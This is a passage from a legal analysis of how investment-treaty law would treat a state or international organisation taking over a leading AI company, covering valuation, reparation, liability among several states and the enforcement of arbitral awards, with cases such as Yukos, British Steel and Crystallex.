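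In *Bear Creek v Peru* (2017), a Canadian company claimed $522 million for an unbuilt silver mine and received about $18 million, roughly the amount it had invested. Local communities had protested strongly against the mine, and the tribunal was not convinced that it would ever have operated.

L is in a much better position than either mining company because it has customers, and investors already value it at $800 billion. If A persuaded a tribunal that this valuation was speculative, though, the choice of method would still matter very much to the fund. If the fund had bought its stake early for $4 billion, an award based on its spending would give it $4 billion plus interest. The danger is greater for investors in companies with nothing to sell. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had not released a product and had raised only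 about $3 billion.

A could also argue that a buyer would have paid less because of the risk of regulation. Assume that L is worth $800 billion without new rules, and that there is a 50% chance of a lawful cap on training that would halve its value and require no compensation. The fund's stake is worth $40 billion without the cap and $20 billion with it, so its expected value is $30 billion.

This reduction is legitimate only if the $40 billion does not already reflect the risk. If shareholders had allowed for the cap when they valued L at $800 billion, deducting it again would count the same risk twice. A would also need evidence that the cap was a real prospect, such as a bill before its legislature. In *Bilcon v Canada* (2019), the tribunal found that an American family had lost a fair chance of environmental approval for a proposed quarry. The family sought more than $400 million but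 could not show that the quarry would probably have been approved, so the tribunal awarded $7 million for the lost opportunity.

### Full reparation for an unlawful taking

A state that expropriates property unlawfully can owe more than the compensation a treaty requires for a lawful expropriation. In 1922 Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, in breach of a convention with Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1928 that reparation must "as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". For a lawful expropriation, the state would only have to pay the property's value on the day of the taking, plus interest. For an unlawful one, reparation should put the owner in the position it would probably have been in if the state had obeyed the law. Germany and Poland settled before the Court fixed an amount.

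The *ADC* tribunal applied this principle to Budapest airport. It held that the treaty's compensation clause covered only lawful takings and that Hungary's taking was unlawful. Because the investment had become much more valuable since 2002, the tribunal valued it at the date of the award in 2006 and awarded $76.2 million. An investor can also keep the date of the taking if that gives a higher figure, as the tribunal expressly held in *Yukos*, where it awarded $50 billion.

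If L doubled in value to $1.6 trillion before the award, an unlawful taking could therefore cost A $80 billion for the fund's stake, while a lawful one would cost $51 billion including five years' interest. Giving the shareholders a fair hearing and meeting the treaty's other conditions would then save A $29 billion on this stake alone.

A would dispute why L had doubled. If P paid for training runs ten times larger than L could afford and barred everyone else from competing, much of the growth would come from the takeover. Under the *Chorzów* principle, the fund could claim only the growth that L would probably have achieved under private ownership.

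Some arbitrators reject the later valuation date. Brigitte Stern dissented on this point in *Quiborax v Bolivia* (2015), a Chilean company's claim over mining concessions. She thought that compensation should reflect the asset's value on the day the investor lost it, and that later events should not increase the amount. Letting the investor choose the better of two dates also means it gains if the price rises but loses nothing if the price falls, an advantage no ordinary owner has. Supporters of the majority's view answer that a state could profit from breaking the law if it kept the gains from a rising price.

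### British Steel

The parties to the British Steel dispute disagree about whether the company was worth anything. Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020 for about £70 million and pledged to invest £1.2 billion.

In July 2024 Jingye told the government that its financial position was "unsustainable", according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). Jingye later put its losses at £700,000 a day, or about £255 million a year. On 24 March 2025 the government offered £500 million to help replace the blast furnaces with electric ones. Jingye considered the offer too low and its conditions onerous, and announced that it would consult on closing the furnaces. A week later officials learned that the company's orders of raw materials were being cancelled or diverted. A blast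 furnace that runs out of material and cools is costly to restart.

Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on 12 April, and ministers began issuing instructions to British Steel. Jingye, the owner, kept its shares, but its representatives lost access to the site and the accounts. The Act's *Compensation scheme* section allows ministers to provide for compensation but does not require them to, and any payment would go to British Steel instead of Jingye. The business secretary had already put British Steel's market value at zero.

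The two sides then negotiated over a sale. AIST's *Jingye Rejects UK Government's Offer to Take Control of British Steel* (2026) cites a Times report that Jingye had asked for £1 billion and rejected an offer of £50 million to £100 million. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to nationalise the company, under which an independent valuer would decide what compensation, if any, was due. MPs voted by 287 to 157 against a £500 million limit on combined compensation and financial support, which could have been exceeded only with the Commons' approval (Hansard, 2026). According to Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, the Lords' amendments ensured that the valuer would consider environmental and health and safety liabilities.

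The bill became law on 15 July, and British Steel was nationalised the next day. The government used its power to transfer property rather than shares, which makes directly relevant the treaty clause protecting Chinese shareholders when Britain takes a local company's assets. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the minister Blair McDougall told MPs that the government would appoint the valuer through regulations in the autumn and that compensation "could be nil".

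Jingye had begun consultations under the treaty in June, according to Caixin's *Chinese Owner of British Steel Seeks Compensation From U.K. After State Takeover* (2026). Argus Media reported that Jingye at first complained of not receiving "reasonable compensation", which is the treaty's own wording. By 13 July it was demanding "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, according to Reuters' *Jingye Steel demands full compensation for British Steel takeover* (2026). After the nationalisation it called the takeover "outright robbery" and reserved the right to go to arbitration. *China firm seeks damages over state control of British Steel* (Martin, 2026) summarises the full statement.

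On 25 August Jingye repeated its demand and threatened legal action. SteelOrbis reported that Jingye had still received no substantive response. In early September the official list of regulations under the UK's Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 contained two instruments for the transfer but no compensation scheme. The treaty allows arbitration six months after written notice of a dispute, so if Jingye gave that notice in June, it can file from about December 2026. The clause that limits arbitration to the amount of compensation is less of an obstacle now that Britain has openly taken the company.

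Jingye's £1 billion is close to the £1.2 billion it says it invested, but an owner's spending on a company does not determine what a buyer would pay for it. British officials also dispute the investment figure because much of the money came as loans from companies linked to Jingye (Kadıoğlu, 2026, *UK government and Jingye at odds over British Steel compensation*). Jingye could claim the loans as investments in their own right, since treaties commonly protect claims to money. But a loan to a company that cannot repay it is worth much less than its face value.

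The choice of valuation date may not help Jingye much. In April 2025 British Steel was losing money heavily and Jingye was preparing to close its furnaces. By July 2026 British Steel also owed the government the money that had kept it running, which had already reached £359 million at the end of January. Jingye could fairly argue that a valuer should ignore that debt, because it arose after the government took control.

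Jingye also argues that the government's extreme measures prove the company's "profound value". The measures show that Britain badly wanted to keep making steel, but a private buyer would not have paid for jobs in Scunthorpe or a secure supply of railway track. The £500 million grant that Jingye rejected is better evidence for its claim, because a buyer might have paid something for the prospect of such a large subsidy, although the conditions that put Jingye off would have reduced the price.

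The cost of cleaning up the site could be the most disputed deduction. The industry minister, Chris McDonald, told MPs that the valuer should take environmental liabilities into account, but also that the government hoped to avoid most of them by keeping the plant open. Jingye can object to a deduction for costs that may never arise. The government can reply that a buyer in April 2025 would have expected to face them soon, because Jingye was planning to close the furnaces. If the valuer accepts this, compensation of zero is quite possible, and the *Biwater* tribunal's refusal to award damages for a worthless water company would support that outcome.

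### The argument against crippling compensation

Full compensation can be more than a state can afford. The $5.8 billion award against Pakistan in *Tethyan* came in the same month as a $6 billion loan programme from the International Monetary Fund. Martins Paparinskis's *A Case Against Crippling Compensation in International Law of State Responsibility* (2020) argues that the law should not require a state to pay sums that would cripple it or its people.

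Limiting compensation according to a state's ability to pay has some basis in earlier law. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft articles on state responsibility provided that reparation must never deprive a population of its means of subsistence, though the Commission left this out of the final text in 2001. The two main UN human rights covenants contain a similar rule. In 2009 the commission deciding war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia considered whether its awards could be too heavy for two very poor countries, but found that they were not excessive. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. It was satisfied that Uganda could afford this, so it did not decide whether a poorer state would owe less.

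Defenders of full compensation reply that a state which expropriates a company also gets the company. If A pays $800 billion for L, it owns something worth $800 billion and can sell part of it to cover the cost. A limit based on ability to pay could also encourage larger takings, because a state that took one company would owe the full price while a state that took a whole industry might owe only a fraction of it. Treaties that require fair market value also make no exception for poor states, so a tribunal that reduced the price would be rewriting the parties' agreement.

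The point that the state gets the company is persuasive for an open purchase of L, but much weaker if a state destroys value without acquiring anything. Pakistan, for example, did not gain a working mine by refusing Tethyan's lease. The point is also weaker for damages based on later growth. If A's economy produced $500 billion a year, the lawful price of the fund's stake would be $40 billion, or 8% of annual output. If the taking was unlawful and L had since doubled in value, the award would be $80 billion, or 16%. Paparinskis's argument concerns the general law on wrongful acts, so it fits the extra $40 billion better than the price set by the treaty.

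The United States would hardly face this problem, since the whole $800 billion is about a ninth of annual federal spending. A smaller state could ask to pay in instalments with interest. It would also have some protection if it failed to pay, because the ICSID Convention leaves in place the national laws that stop creditors from seizing property such as embassies and military equipment. The state would still owe the full debt, but the investor would bear much of the risk that it never pays.

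## Who is liable when several states or an international organisation take over a company

States designed investment arbitration for disputes between one investor and one host state, but in a joint project several parties may share the host state's role. One government may pass the law that takes the company, several may vote for the takeover, and an international body may end up owning it. The fund from C would have to show which of them broke a promise to it, and then find a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over that party. The second task is often harder, because a state or organisation can be responsible for a wrong under international law even if the victim has nowhere to sue.

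C's treaty with A covers only investments in A, any treaty between C and B covers only investments in B, and neither binds P.

### Attribution and shared responsibility

The International Law Commission has written articles on the responsibility of states (2001) and on the responsibility of international organisations (2011). Courts and tribunals treat most of the articles on states as customary law. They have applied the articles on international organisations much less often, and some of those rules are based on little practice.

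Under Article 4 of the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including its parliament, ministers and courts, regardless of who benefits. If A's parliament transfers L's shares to P, the taking is A's act even though A keeps nothing.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrong is responsible if it knows the circumstances and would also have acted wrongfully had it committed the act itself. Suppose B sends engineers to help A move L's computers, knowing that A does not intend to pay the shareholders. B never signed A's treaty with C, so it has not broken that treaty. Any treaty between B and C would normally cover only investments in B, and L is in A. C could argue that B helped A violate the customary rule on taking foreigners' property, but only C could bring that claim, and only in a court whose jurisdiction B had accepted.

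Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible but may not recover more than it lost. In *Nauru v Australia* (1992), Nauru sued only Australia over phosphate mining during the decades when Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered the island together. The International Court of Justice let the case go ahead without the other two, and left open whether Australia would owe all of the damages or only a share. Australia settled the next year. D could rely on this case if it sued A over a decision that A and B had taken together.

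Under Article 61 of the 2011 articles, a member state is responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by causing an international organisation to do what the state itself may not do. This applies even if the organisation breaks no obligation of its own, which matters here because P has made no promises to C. The Commission's commentary adds that circumvention implies an intention to avoid the obligation. A founder that held 52% of the votes and proposed the takeover to escape its treaties would probably meet this test, but a founder with 6% that voted against the takeover would not.

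Under Article 62, a member is not liable for the organisation's own wrongs merely because it is a member. It is liable only if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, its liability is presumed to be subsidiary, so the injured party should claim against the organisation first.

### Why investors can rarely sue an organisation

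International organisations usually do not sign investment treaties, so P would have made no treaty promise to the fund from C and would not have consented to arbitrate with it. Only states can join the ICSID Convention. The European Union is an exception among organisations because it has signed some investment agreements, including the Energy Charter Treaty. Nord Stream 2, the Swiss company behind a Russian gas pipeline, used that treaty to bring a claim against the EU in 2019.

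International organisations also usually have immunity in national courts, mainly because the courts of one member could otherwise control a body that belongs to all of them. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two British computer specialists who had worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt through outside firms asked the German courts to recognise them as the agency's employees. The courts upheld the agency's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation and considered it important that the two men had reasonable alternatives, such as the agency's own appeals board.

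This reasoning suggests that a European court might refuse P immunity if L's shareholders had no other remedy. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, and said that the lack of another remedy did not automatically make immunity unlawful. That case concerned a peacekeeping mission under the Security Council's authority, so P could not be sure of the same immunity.

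American law gives organisations less protection. In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen from the Indian state of Gujarat sued the World Bank's private-sector lender over pollution from a coal plant it had financed. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. The Supreme Court held that this means the immunity governments have today, which does not cover much of their commercial activity, and not the almost complete immunity they had in 1945, as the lender had argued. The farmers and fishermen still lost, because the lower courts found that their complaint was mainly about conduct in India.

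If A were the United States, the fund might be able to sue P in an American court. The law on foreign governments' immunity has an exception for some property taken in violation of international law, and the fund could argue that this exception also applies to P. P's founders could prevent such a suit by writing full immunity into the founding treaty, since the Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's charter can give it more protection than the statute does.

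### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Basel and serves central banks, has bought out private shareholders against their will. Seven governments created it by treaty in 1930 as a company limited by shares. Some central banks sold their shares to the public, but the private shareholders never had votes.

In September 2000 the bank's board proposed to restrict ownership to central banks. Private investors then held 72,648 shares, or 13.73% of the total. On 8 January 2001 a general meeting changed the bank's statutes and recalled these shares for 16,000 Swiss francs each. This price was 95% above the market price of the American issue, 105% above that of the Belgian issue and 155% above that of the French issue.

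Three shareholders took the bank to a special tribunal that the 1930 settlement provided for. Horst Reineccius and the investment fund First Eagle objected to the price, while Pierre Mathieu argued that the recall itself was unlawful.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2002), the tribunal upheld the recall, finding that the statutes allowed the general meeting to amend them in this way. It added that the recall would also have met the public-interest and non-discrimination conditions for a lawful expropriation. It held that an organisation's measure is in the public interest if it is "rationally, proportionately and necessarily related" to one of the organisation's legitimate international purposes. The bank had shown that private shareholders limited its freedom to decide how to use its profits and had made it harder to negotiate immunities with some countries. Treating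 private investors differently from central banks was not discriminatory, because the two groups had had a different status from the start.

The tribunal rejected the bank's argument that it had exercised sovereign powers. An organisation does not acquire a state's sovereign powers just by being international. P would therefore need legal authority from its members to take anything from L.

The bank lost on the price, although it had already paid about twice the market value and the tribunal accepted that this would have satisfied the general law of expropriation. The bank's statutes took precedence over that law, and the tribunal inferred from them that every share had an equal right to the bank's assets. It therefore based the price on net asset value (the bank's assets minus its debts). It deducted 30% because the bank had consistently applied that discount when it sold new shares to central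 banks.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2003) gives the calculation per share:

| Item | Swiss francs |
| --- | --- |
| Net assets, excluding buildings | 33,936.00 |
| Buildings and their contents | 317.66 |
| Total | 34,253.66 |
| Total after the 30% discount | 23,977.56 |
| Already paid | 16,000.00 |
| Still owed | 7,977.56 |

Interest at 5% a year brought the additional payment to 9,052.90 francs per share. BIS (2003) announced that it would pay this to all its former private shareholders, not only the three claimants. For 72,648 shares, the total is about 658 million francs.

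Before the arbitration, First Eagle had sued in an American court. The tribunal held that anyone who bought the bank's shares accepted its statutes, including the rule that shareholders must take such disputes to the special tribunal. It ordered First Eagle to reimburse the $587,413.49 the bank had spent on the American case. But it also cited *Waite and Kennedy* for the principle that an organisation with immunity must offer fair access to justice, and made the bank bear the full costs of the arbitration so that small shareholders could afford to bring claims.

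L's shareholders could cite the case to show that an organisation must pay for the shares it takes, but the case would not give them a tribunal to hear their claim. The bank's investors had one because they owned shares in the organisation itself, whereas the fund from C owns shares in L and has no agreement with P.

### Westland and the Arab Organization for Industrialization

Omnilex's *Arbitration jurisdiction and public policy in AOI case*, which reproduces a 1994 Swiss judgment, recounts how Westland, a British helicopter maker, had a contract with an international organisation and tried to make the organisation's member states pay. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization (AOI) in 1975 to develop an arms industry. In February 1978 the AOI and Westland agreed to set up a joint company to make helicopters in Egypt. After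 Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979, the other three members decided to dissolve the AOI from 1 July.

Westland began an arbitration in 1980 against the AOI, its four member states and the joint company. The states had not signed Westland's contracts, which contained the arbitration clauses. In 1984 the arbitrators decided that the clauses bound the states anyway, because the AOI and its members formed a single entity. *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016), a commentary on the arbitration, calls it the first case to raise the question of whether states are liable for an organisation's wrongs.

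Egypt challenged the 1984 decision in the Swiss courts and won. In 1988 Switzerland's highest court confirmed that an arbitration clause signed by an organisation does not bind the states that founded it. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had not taken part in the arbitration or challenged the decision, so the case continued against them.

In 1991 the arbitrators no longer accepted that the AOI and its members were a single entity, but they still held these three states liable because of the trust that the founders had created. The founders had not chosen a legal form that excluded their own liability, and the AOI's statutes required them to make a large financial commitment. Westland had therefore reasonably expected them to support the AOI and had gone without the usual guarantees. The states had to pay whatever the AOI could not. The International Law Commission later cited this reasoning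 as an example of the reliance that Article 62 requires.

The final award, in 1993, was for £364.7 million plus interest. That was about twice Westland's stock-market value, which The Independent's *Westland triumphs in pounds 400m battle* put at £180 million. The three states appealed and lost in 1994. The Swiss court held that they had missed their chance ten years earlier to contest the arbitrators' jurisdiction. It also found that holding member states liable for an organisation's obligations does not violate public policy. But it did not decide whether the arbitrators had applied the law correctly, which weakens the award as a precedent.

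Egypt thus escaped the arbitration, although it had taken over the AOI's assets, while three states that had not taken part in it owed hundreds of millions. Westland also had trouble collecting. In *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation*, an English case about money held at six London banks, an Egyptian body claimed to be the AOI or its successor under Egyptian law. The judge held that an English court could not decide whether the other members' breach of the AOI treaty justified the Egyptian laws that body relied on.

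According to Global Arbitration News' *Swiss Supreme Court Confirms High Barrier* (2020), arbitrators later relied on the 1988 ruling when they refused to hear a claim against Libya over a contract that a state-owned Libyan body had signed. The claimants were a Turkish joint venture and its two member companies, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in 2019* (2020) reports that the court dismissed their appeal. English law has also protected member states. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued its member governments, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the members were not liable for the council's debts.

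The argument about trust would help a cloud company that supplied P on credit much more than it would help the fund from C. The cloud company could say that it dealt with P because rich governments backed P. The fund invested in L before P existed, so it cannot have relied on P's members.

### Eurotunnel and the joint commission

P might not be a separate organisation. Britain and France supervise the Channel Tunnel through an Intergovernmental Commission, which consists of officials from both countries and has no legal personality. Eurotunnel, the private group that runs the tunnel, had a concession agreement with both governments that provided for arbitration.

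In September 1999 a hostel for migrants opened at Sangatte, close to the Channel Tunnel's French terminal. Over the next three years many migrants broke into the terminal to reach England by train. Eurotunnel claimed for the disruption and the cost of extra security. It also complained about French subsidies to SeaFrance, a competing ferry company, but the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over that complaint.

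In *Eurotunnel v United Kingdom and France* (2007), the tribunal held both states liable for failing to protect the Channel Tunnel terminal. They shared a duty to keep the tunnel running safely and had not taken adequate steps through their joint commission, so both were responsible for its failure. The tribunal did not hold each state liable for everything the other did alone. One arbitrator, Lord Millett, dissented because he did not think Britain was liable.

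If A and B ran P through a similar commission, an order from P would be an act of both states. But Eurotunnel could sue both governments only because both had signed its concession agreement, and the fund from C has no such agreement with B. Forethought modelled its project on Intelsat, which began without legal personality in 1964 and acquired it in 1973. If a joint AI project also acquired legal personality after it began, the date of the takeover would affect who was responsible for it.

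### Who would answer for the takeover of L

If state A passes a law that transfers company L to organisation P, the fund from state C can bring its whole $40 billion claim against A. A cannot use P's ownership of the company as a defence. Any agreement between A and state B to share the cost would not limit what A owes the fund.

The answer is probably the same if P's governing board orders the transfer and A's officials carry it out. A might argue that P's founding treaty left it no choice. In *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), Ireland had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased, because EU law required it to. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state remains responsible for its officials' acts even when they carry out an organisation's rules, but it found no violation because it presumed that the EU protected rights adequately. A would benefit from a similar presumption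 only if P also protected rights adequately, for instance by giving shareholders access to an independent court.

A's best authority is *Electrabel v Hungary*, in which the tribunal held that Hungary was not liable for doing what a binding European Commission decision required. But Electrabel sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which recognised the EU's power to bind its members, whereas C's treaty with A presumably does not mention P. A and B cannot reduce C's rights by a treaty between themselves.

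A's position is stronger if P acts alone. Suppose A's law gives P a general power over AI companies, and P's own staff later take over L's computers without any further act by A. The fund could argue that A's law made the taking possible, or that A is responsible under Article 61 for circumventing its treaty. The second argument would be fairly strong if A controlled 52% of P's votes. A would answer that its law took nothing when parliament passed it, and that P decided independently.

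If B seizes only the $20 billion subsidiary, the fund can claim its $1 billion share from B, provided a treaty between B and C protects indirect holdings. The fund would have nothing left to claim from B if A had already paid $40 billion for its shares, because that price would have included the subsidiary.

The fund is unlikely to recover the other $39 billion from B. B may have voted for the takeover, financed P and gained access to L's models, but a treaty between B and C would normally protect only investments in B. Even if B were jointly responsible because a commission without legal personality made the decision, the fund would need B's consent to arbitrate.

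| Arrangement | Who is responsible | Where the fund from C can claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A takes L and gives it to P | A | Arbitration against A for $40 billion |
| P orders the transfer and A's officials carry it out | Probably A | Arbitration against A for $40 billion |
| A joint commission of A and B orders it | A and B | Arbitration against A, but normally not against B for L itself |
| P takes L under a general power | P, and perhaps A | Arbitration against A, with an uncertain result |
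| B takes only the subsidiary | B | Arbitration against B for $1 billion, if a treaty covers indirect holdings |

Investors are most likely to have no forum if P has its own legal personality, full immunity and the power to take companies directly, and its founding treaty does not create a tribunal for shareholders. The fund from C could then sue only A, and might lose because P, not A, had taken the company. The fund from D could not arbitrate against A, and P would be immune from suit in A's courts. D could not take P to the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there.

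## What investors have recovered, and whether claims deter governments

If the fund from C wins its $40 billion in arbitration, it still has to collect the money. The shareholders who won the largest award in history appear to have collected almost none of it, while some owners of nationalised companies received compensation within a few years without winning any case. Claims can also lead governments to drop or weaken policies for fear of the cost, even without an award.

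### Anglo-Iranian Oil and the Suez Canal Company

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, ran Iran's oil industry under a 1933 concession, and the British government owned most of its shares. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951. Britain sued at the International Court of Justice, which held in July 1952, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction because Iran had accepted its authority only for disputes about certain treaties. Britain argued that the concession was in effect a treaty, but the Court regarded it as a contract between a government and a foreign company.

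The company also put pressure on Iran by threatening to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil, and the other large oil companies did not buy it. In January 1953 a court in Aden, then a British colony, awarded the company the cargo of the tanker *Rose Mary*, although courts in Italy and Japan let buyers keep their cargoes. Iran's oil exports almost stopped. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the new government negotiated.

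Under the 1954 settlement, Iran kept title to its oil, but a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry. Anglo-Iranian received 40% of the consortium. Iran agreed to pay the company £25 million over ten years, and the other members agreed to pay it about $600 million for their shares, mostly through a charge of 10 cents a barrel.

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. The British government owned 44% of the shares, and French investors held most of the rest. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, promised to pay shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn but withdrew under American pressure.

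The World Bank then mediated a final agreement between Egypt and the company in July 1958. Egypt paid 28.3 million Egyptian pounds (about $81 million) in instalments, finishing ahead of schedule, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt. Egypt had good reasons to settle, since Western governments had frozen its assets and it wanted to borrow from the World Bank. The sum looks small partly because the company's concession was due to expire in 1968.

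L's former shareholders could copy Anglo-Iranian's tactic of suing buyers by suing companies abroad that used L's models through P, arguing that the models still belonged to L. They would probably lose in most countries, because courts are reluctant to question what another state does to property on its own territory. But even a weak lawsuit could make some customers hesitate to use the models.

### How investors enforce awards

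Many states pay awards or negotiate a settlement. If a state refuses, the investor looks for the state's property in other countries and asks the courts there to seize it.

A court in an ICSID member state must enforce an ICSID award without reviewing it. The losing state can ask an ICSID committee to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds such as corruption or a serious breach of procedure.

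National courts have more power under the New York Convention. Courts in the country where the tribunal had its legal seat can set the award aside. Courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce it if, for example, the state never validly agreed to arbitrate or enforcement would violate public policy.

Sovereign immunity also makes awards harder to collect. In many countries, a state that has agreed to arbitrate cannot use immunity to stop a court from recognising the award, but creditors can generally seize only property that the state uses for business. They normally cannot seize embassies, warships or central bank reserves. They also cannot normally seize the property of a state-owned company, unless the company has hardly any independence from the state.

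Even small awards can be hard to collect. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who ran a security firm in St Petersburg, won about $2.35 million in 1998 after Russia took his premises. He spent more than a decade pursuing Russian property through the courts, including a building in Cologne.

Rich democracies also resist payment. Investors in renewable energy had won 31 of 43 concluded cases against Spain by the end of 2024, according to UNCTAD, but Spain has not paid most of those awards. It argues that EU law forbids payment, and in 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be unlawful state aid. Courts outside the EU have been less sympathetic. Australia's highest court ruled in 2023 that Spain had no immunity from proceedings to recognise and enforce an ICSID award, though Spain could still protect its property from seizure. A might make a similar argument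 if P's founding treaty forbade its members to compensate L's shareholders, but courts in countries outside the project would have little reason to accept it.

An investor's home government can help collect an award. CMS won $133 million from Argentina over frozen gas tariffs, but Argentina did not pay, and CMS sold the award to an affiliate of Bank of America. In 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences because of unpaid awards to American companies. The next year Argentina settled the CMS award and four others, paying mainly in bonds and at a discount of about 25%.

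Some investors accept a new deal with the state instead of cash. After Tethyan won $5.8 billion from Pakistan over the Reko Diq mine, its two owners, Barrick and Antofagasta, settled in 2022. Barrick returned to develop the mine with a 50% stake, and Antofagasta left for $900 million.

### Yukos

In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to three companies that had owned most of Yukos, once Russia's largest oil producer. According to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, the Russian authorities drove Yukos into bankruptcy between 2003 and 2006 with multi-billion-dollar fines for alleged tax arrears. The state-owned oil company Rosneft acquired most of its assets. Meerdink's *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end* (2025) explains that the tribunal found an unlawful expropriation in breach of the Energy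 Charter Treaty.

The tribunal put the shareholders' loss at about $66.7 billion but deducted 25% because Yukos had contributed to its own downfall by abusing tax breaks in some Russian regions. A could ask for a similar deduction if L's breaches of safety or export rules had helped bring about the takeover.

A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016 because Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. An appeals court restored them in 2020. Russia also argued that the shareholders had obtained the awards by fraud. On 17 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal and called the decision "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards, AP (2025) reported. By then, more than eleven years after the tribunal's decision, interest had increased the debt to over $65 billion, according to OSW.

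The Dutch ruling settled whether the awards were valid, but the shareholders still have to find Russian property country by country. In March 2026, London's High Court confirmed that they could enforce the awards in England and held that Russia had given up its immunity, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia appealed. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal ordered it to provide nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it would refuse to pay if it lost. Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports that a US federal court has considered pausing the shareholders' case until an appeals court decides the same issue in another lawsuit.

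The most valuable Russian assets in the West are the central bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022, many of them at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Two of the three shareholder companies are asking the Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, according to Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). They will probably struggle to get it, because central bank reserves usually have special protection. Life.ru's *Суд ЕС не пустил экс-акционеров ЮКОСа в процесс по иску ЦБ РФ* (2026) reports that the EU's court also refused to let the two companies join the Bank of Russia's lawsuit over an EU regulation that restricts the return of the frozen assets.

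Creditors can quickly run out of property to seize, as in Finland. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle into creditors' attempts to collect more than €25 billion there from Russia and the gas company Gazprom. Yukos Capital, a Luxembourg company with a separate award, wants €4.3 billion. Ukraine's state gas company, Naftogaz, wants €4.9 billion for its assets in Crimea. In 2024 Naftogaz secured a freeze on Russian property worth just over €35 million, less than 1% of its claim.

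### Crystallex and Citgo

Crystallex, the Canadian mining company that won $1.2 billion plus interest from Venezuela in 2016, has better prospects because Venezuela owned a valuable business in the United States. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, owned the American refiner Citgo through a Delaware holding company, PDV Holding. PDVSA didn't owe Crystallex anything, but in 2018 a federal court in Delaware found that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that Crystallex could pursue PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding. An appeals court agreed in 2019.

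Venezuela paid Crystallex more than $400 million under a settlement in 2018 and then stopped paying. The Delaware court organised an auction of PDV Holding, and other creditors added claims worth billions more. In November 2025 the judge approved a $5.9 billion sale to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. According to *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum, 2026), Amber seemed close to completing the purchase in January 2026, after Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was removed and arrested.

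Eleven months later the sale was still in dispute. Venezuela appealed, and Crystallex asked the appeals court to make the country's lawyers prove they had authority to represent it, because Delcy Rodríguez now led a new administration (Law360's *Crystallex Warns Of Delay Tactic In Citgo Sale Appeal*). At the hearing, the judges seemed sceptical of the argument that an appearance of bias had tainted the sale order (Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*).

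Gold Reserve, another mining company with an award against Venezuela, has asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). Holders of PDVSA bonds also have a right to money from the sale, because a controlling stake in Citgo Holding secures their bonds. An American appeals court has ruled that the bonds are valid (Varela, *Tribunal de apelaciones de EEUU confirma la validez de los bonos PDVSA*).

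The fund from C might try to follow Crystallex by seizing P's data centres outside A. It would have to show that P was hardly independent of A. This would be much harder than it was with PDVSA, which Venezuela owned entirely, because several states would own P and vote on its decisions. P might also have immunity of its own. A's commercial property would be an easier target, if A had enough abroad.

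### How often investors win, and how much

States have won more cases than investors. Among cases that ended between 1987 and 2025, states won 38% and investors won compensation in 29%, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*. The parties settled 17%, and another 13% ended without a decision. In the remaining 3%, tribunals found a breach but awarded no money.

Investors did worse than usual at ICSID in the year to June 2026. HSF Kramer found that investors won at least part of their claim in 37% of decided cases, down from 57% a year earlier. A single year may not mean much, because ICSID tribunals decide few cases.

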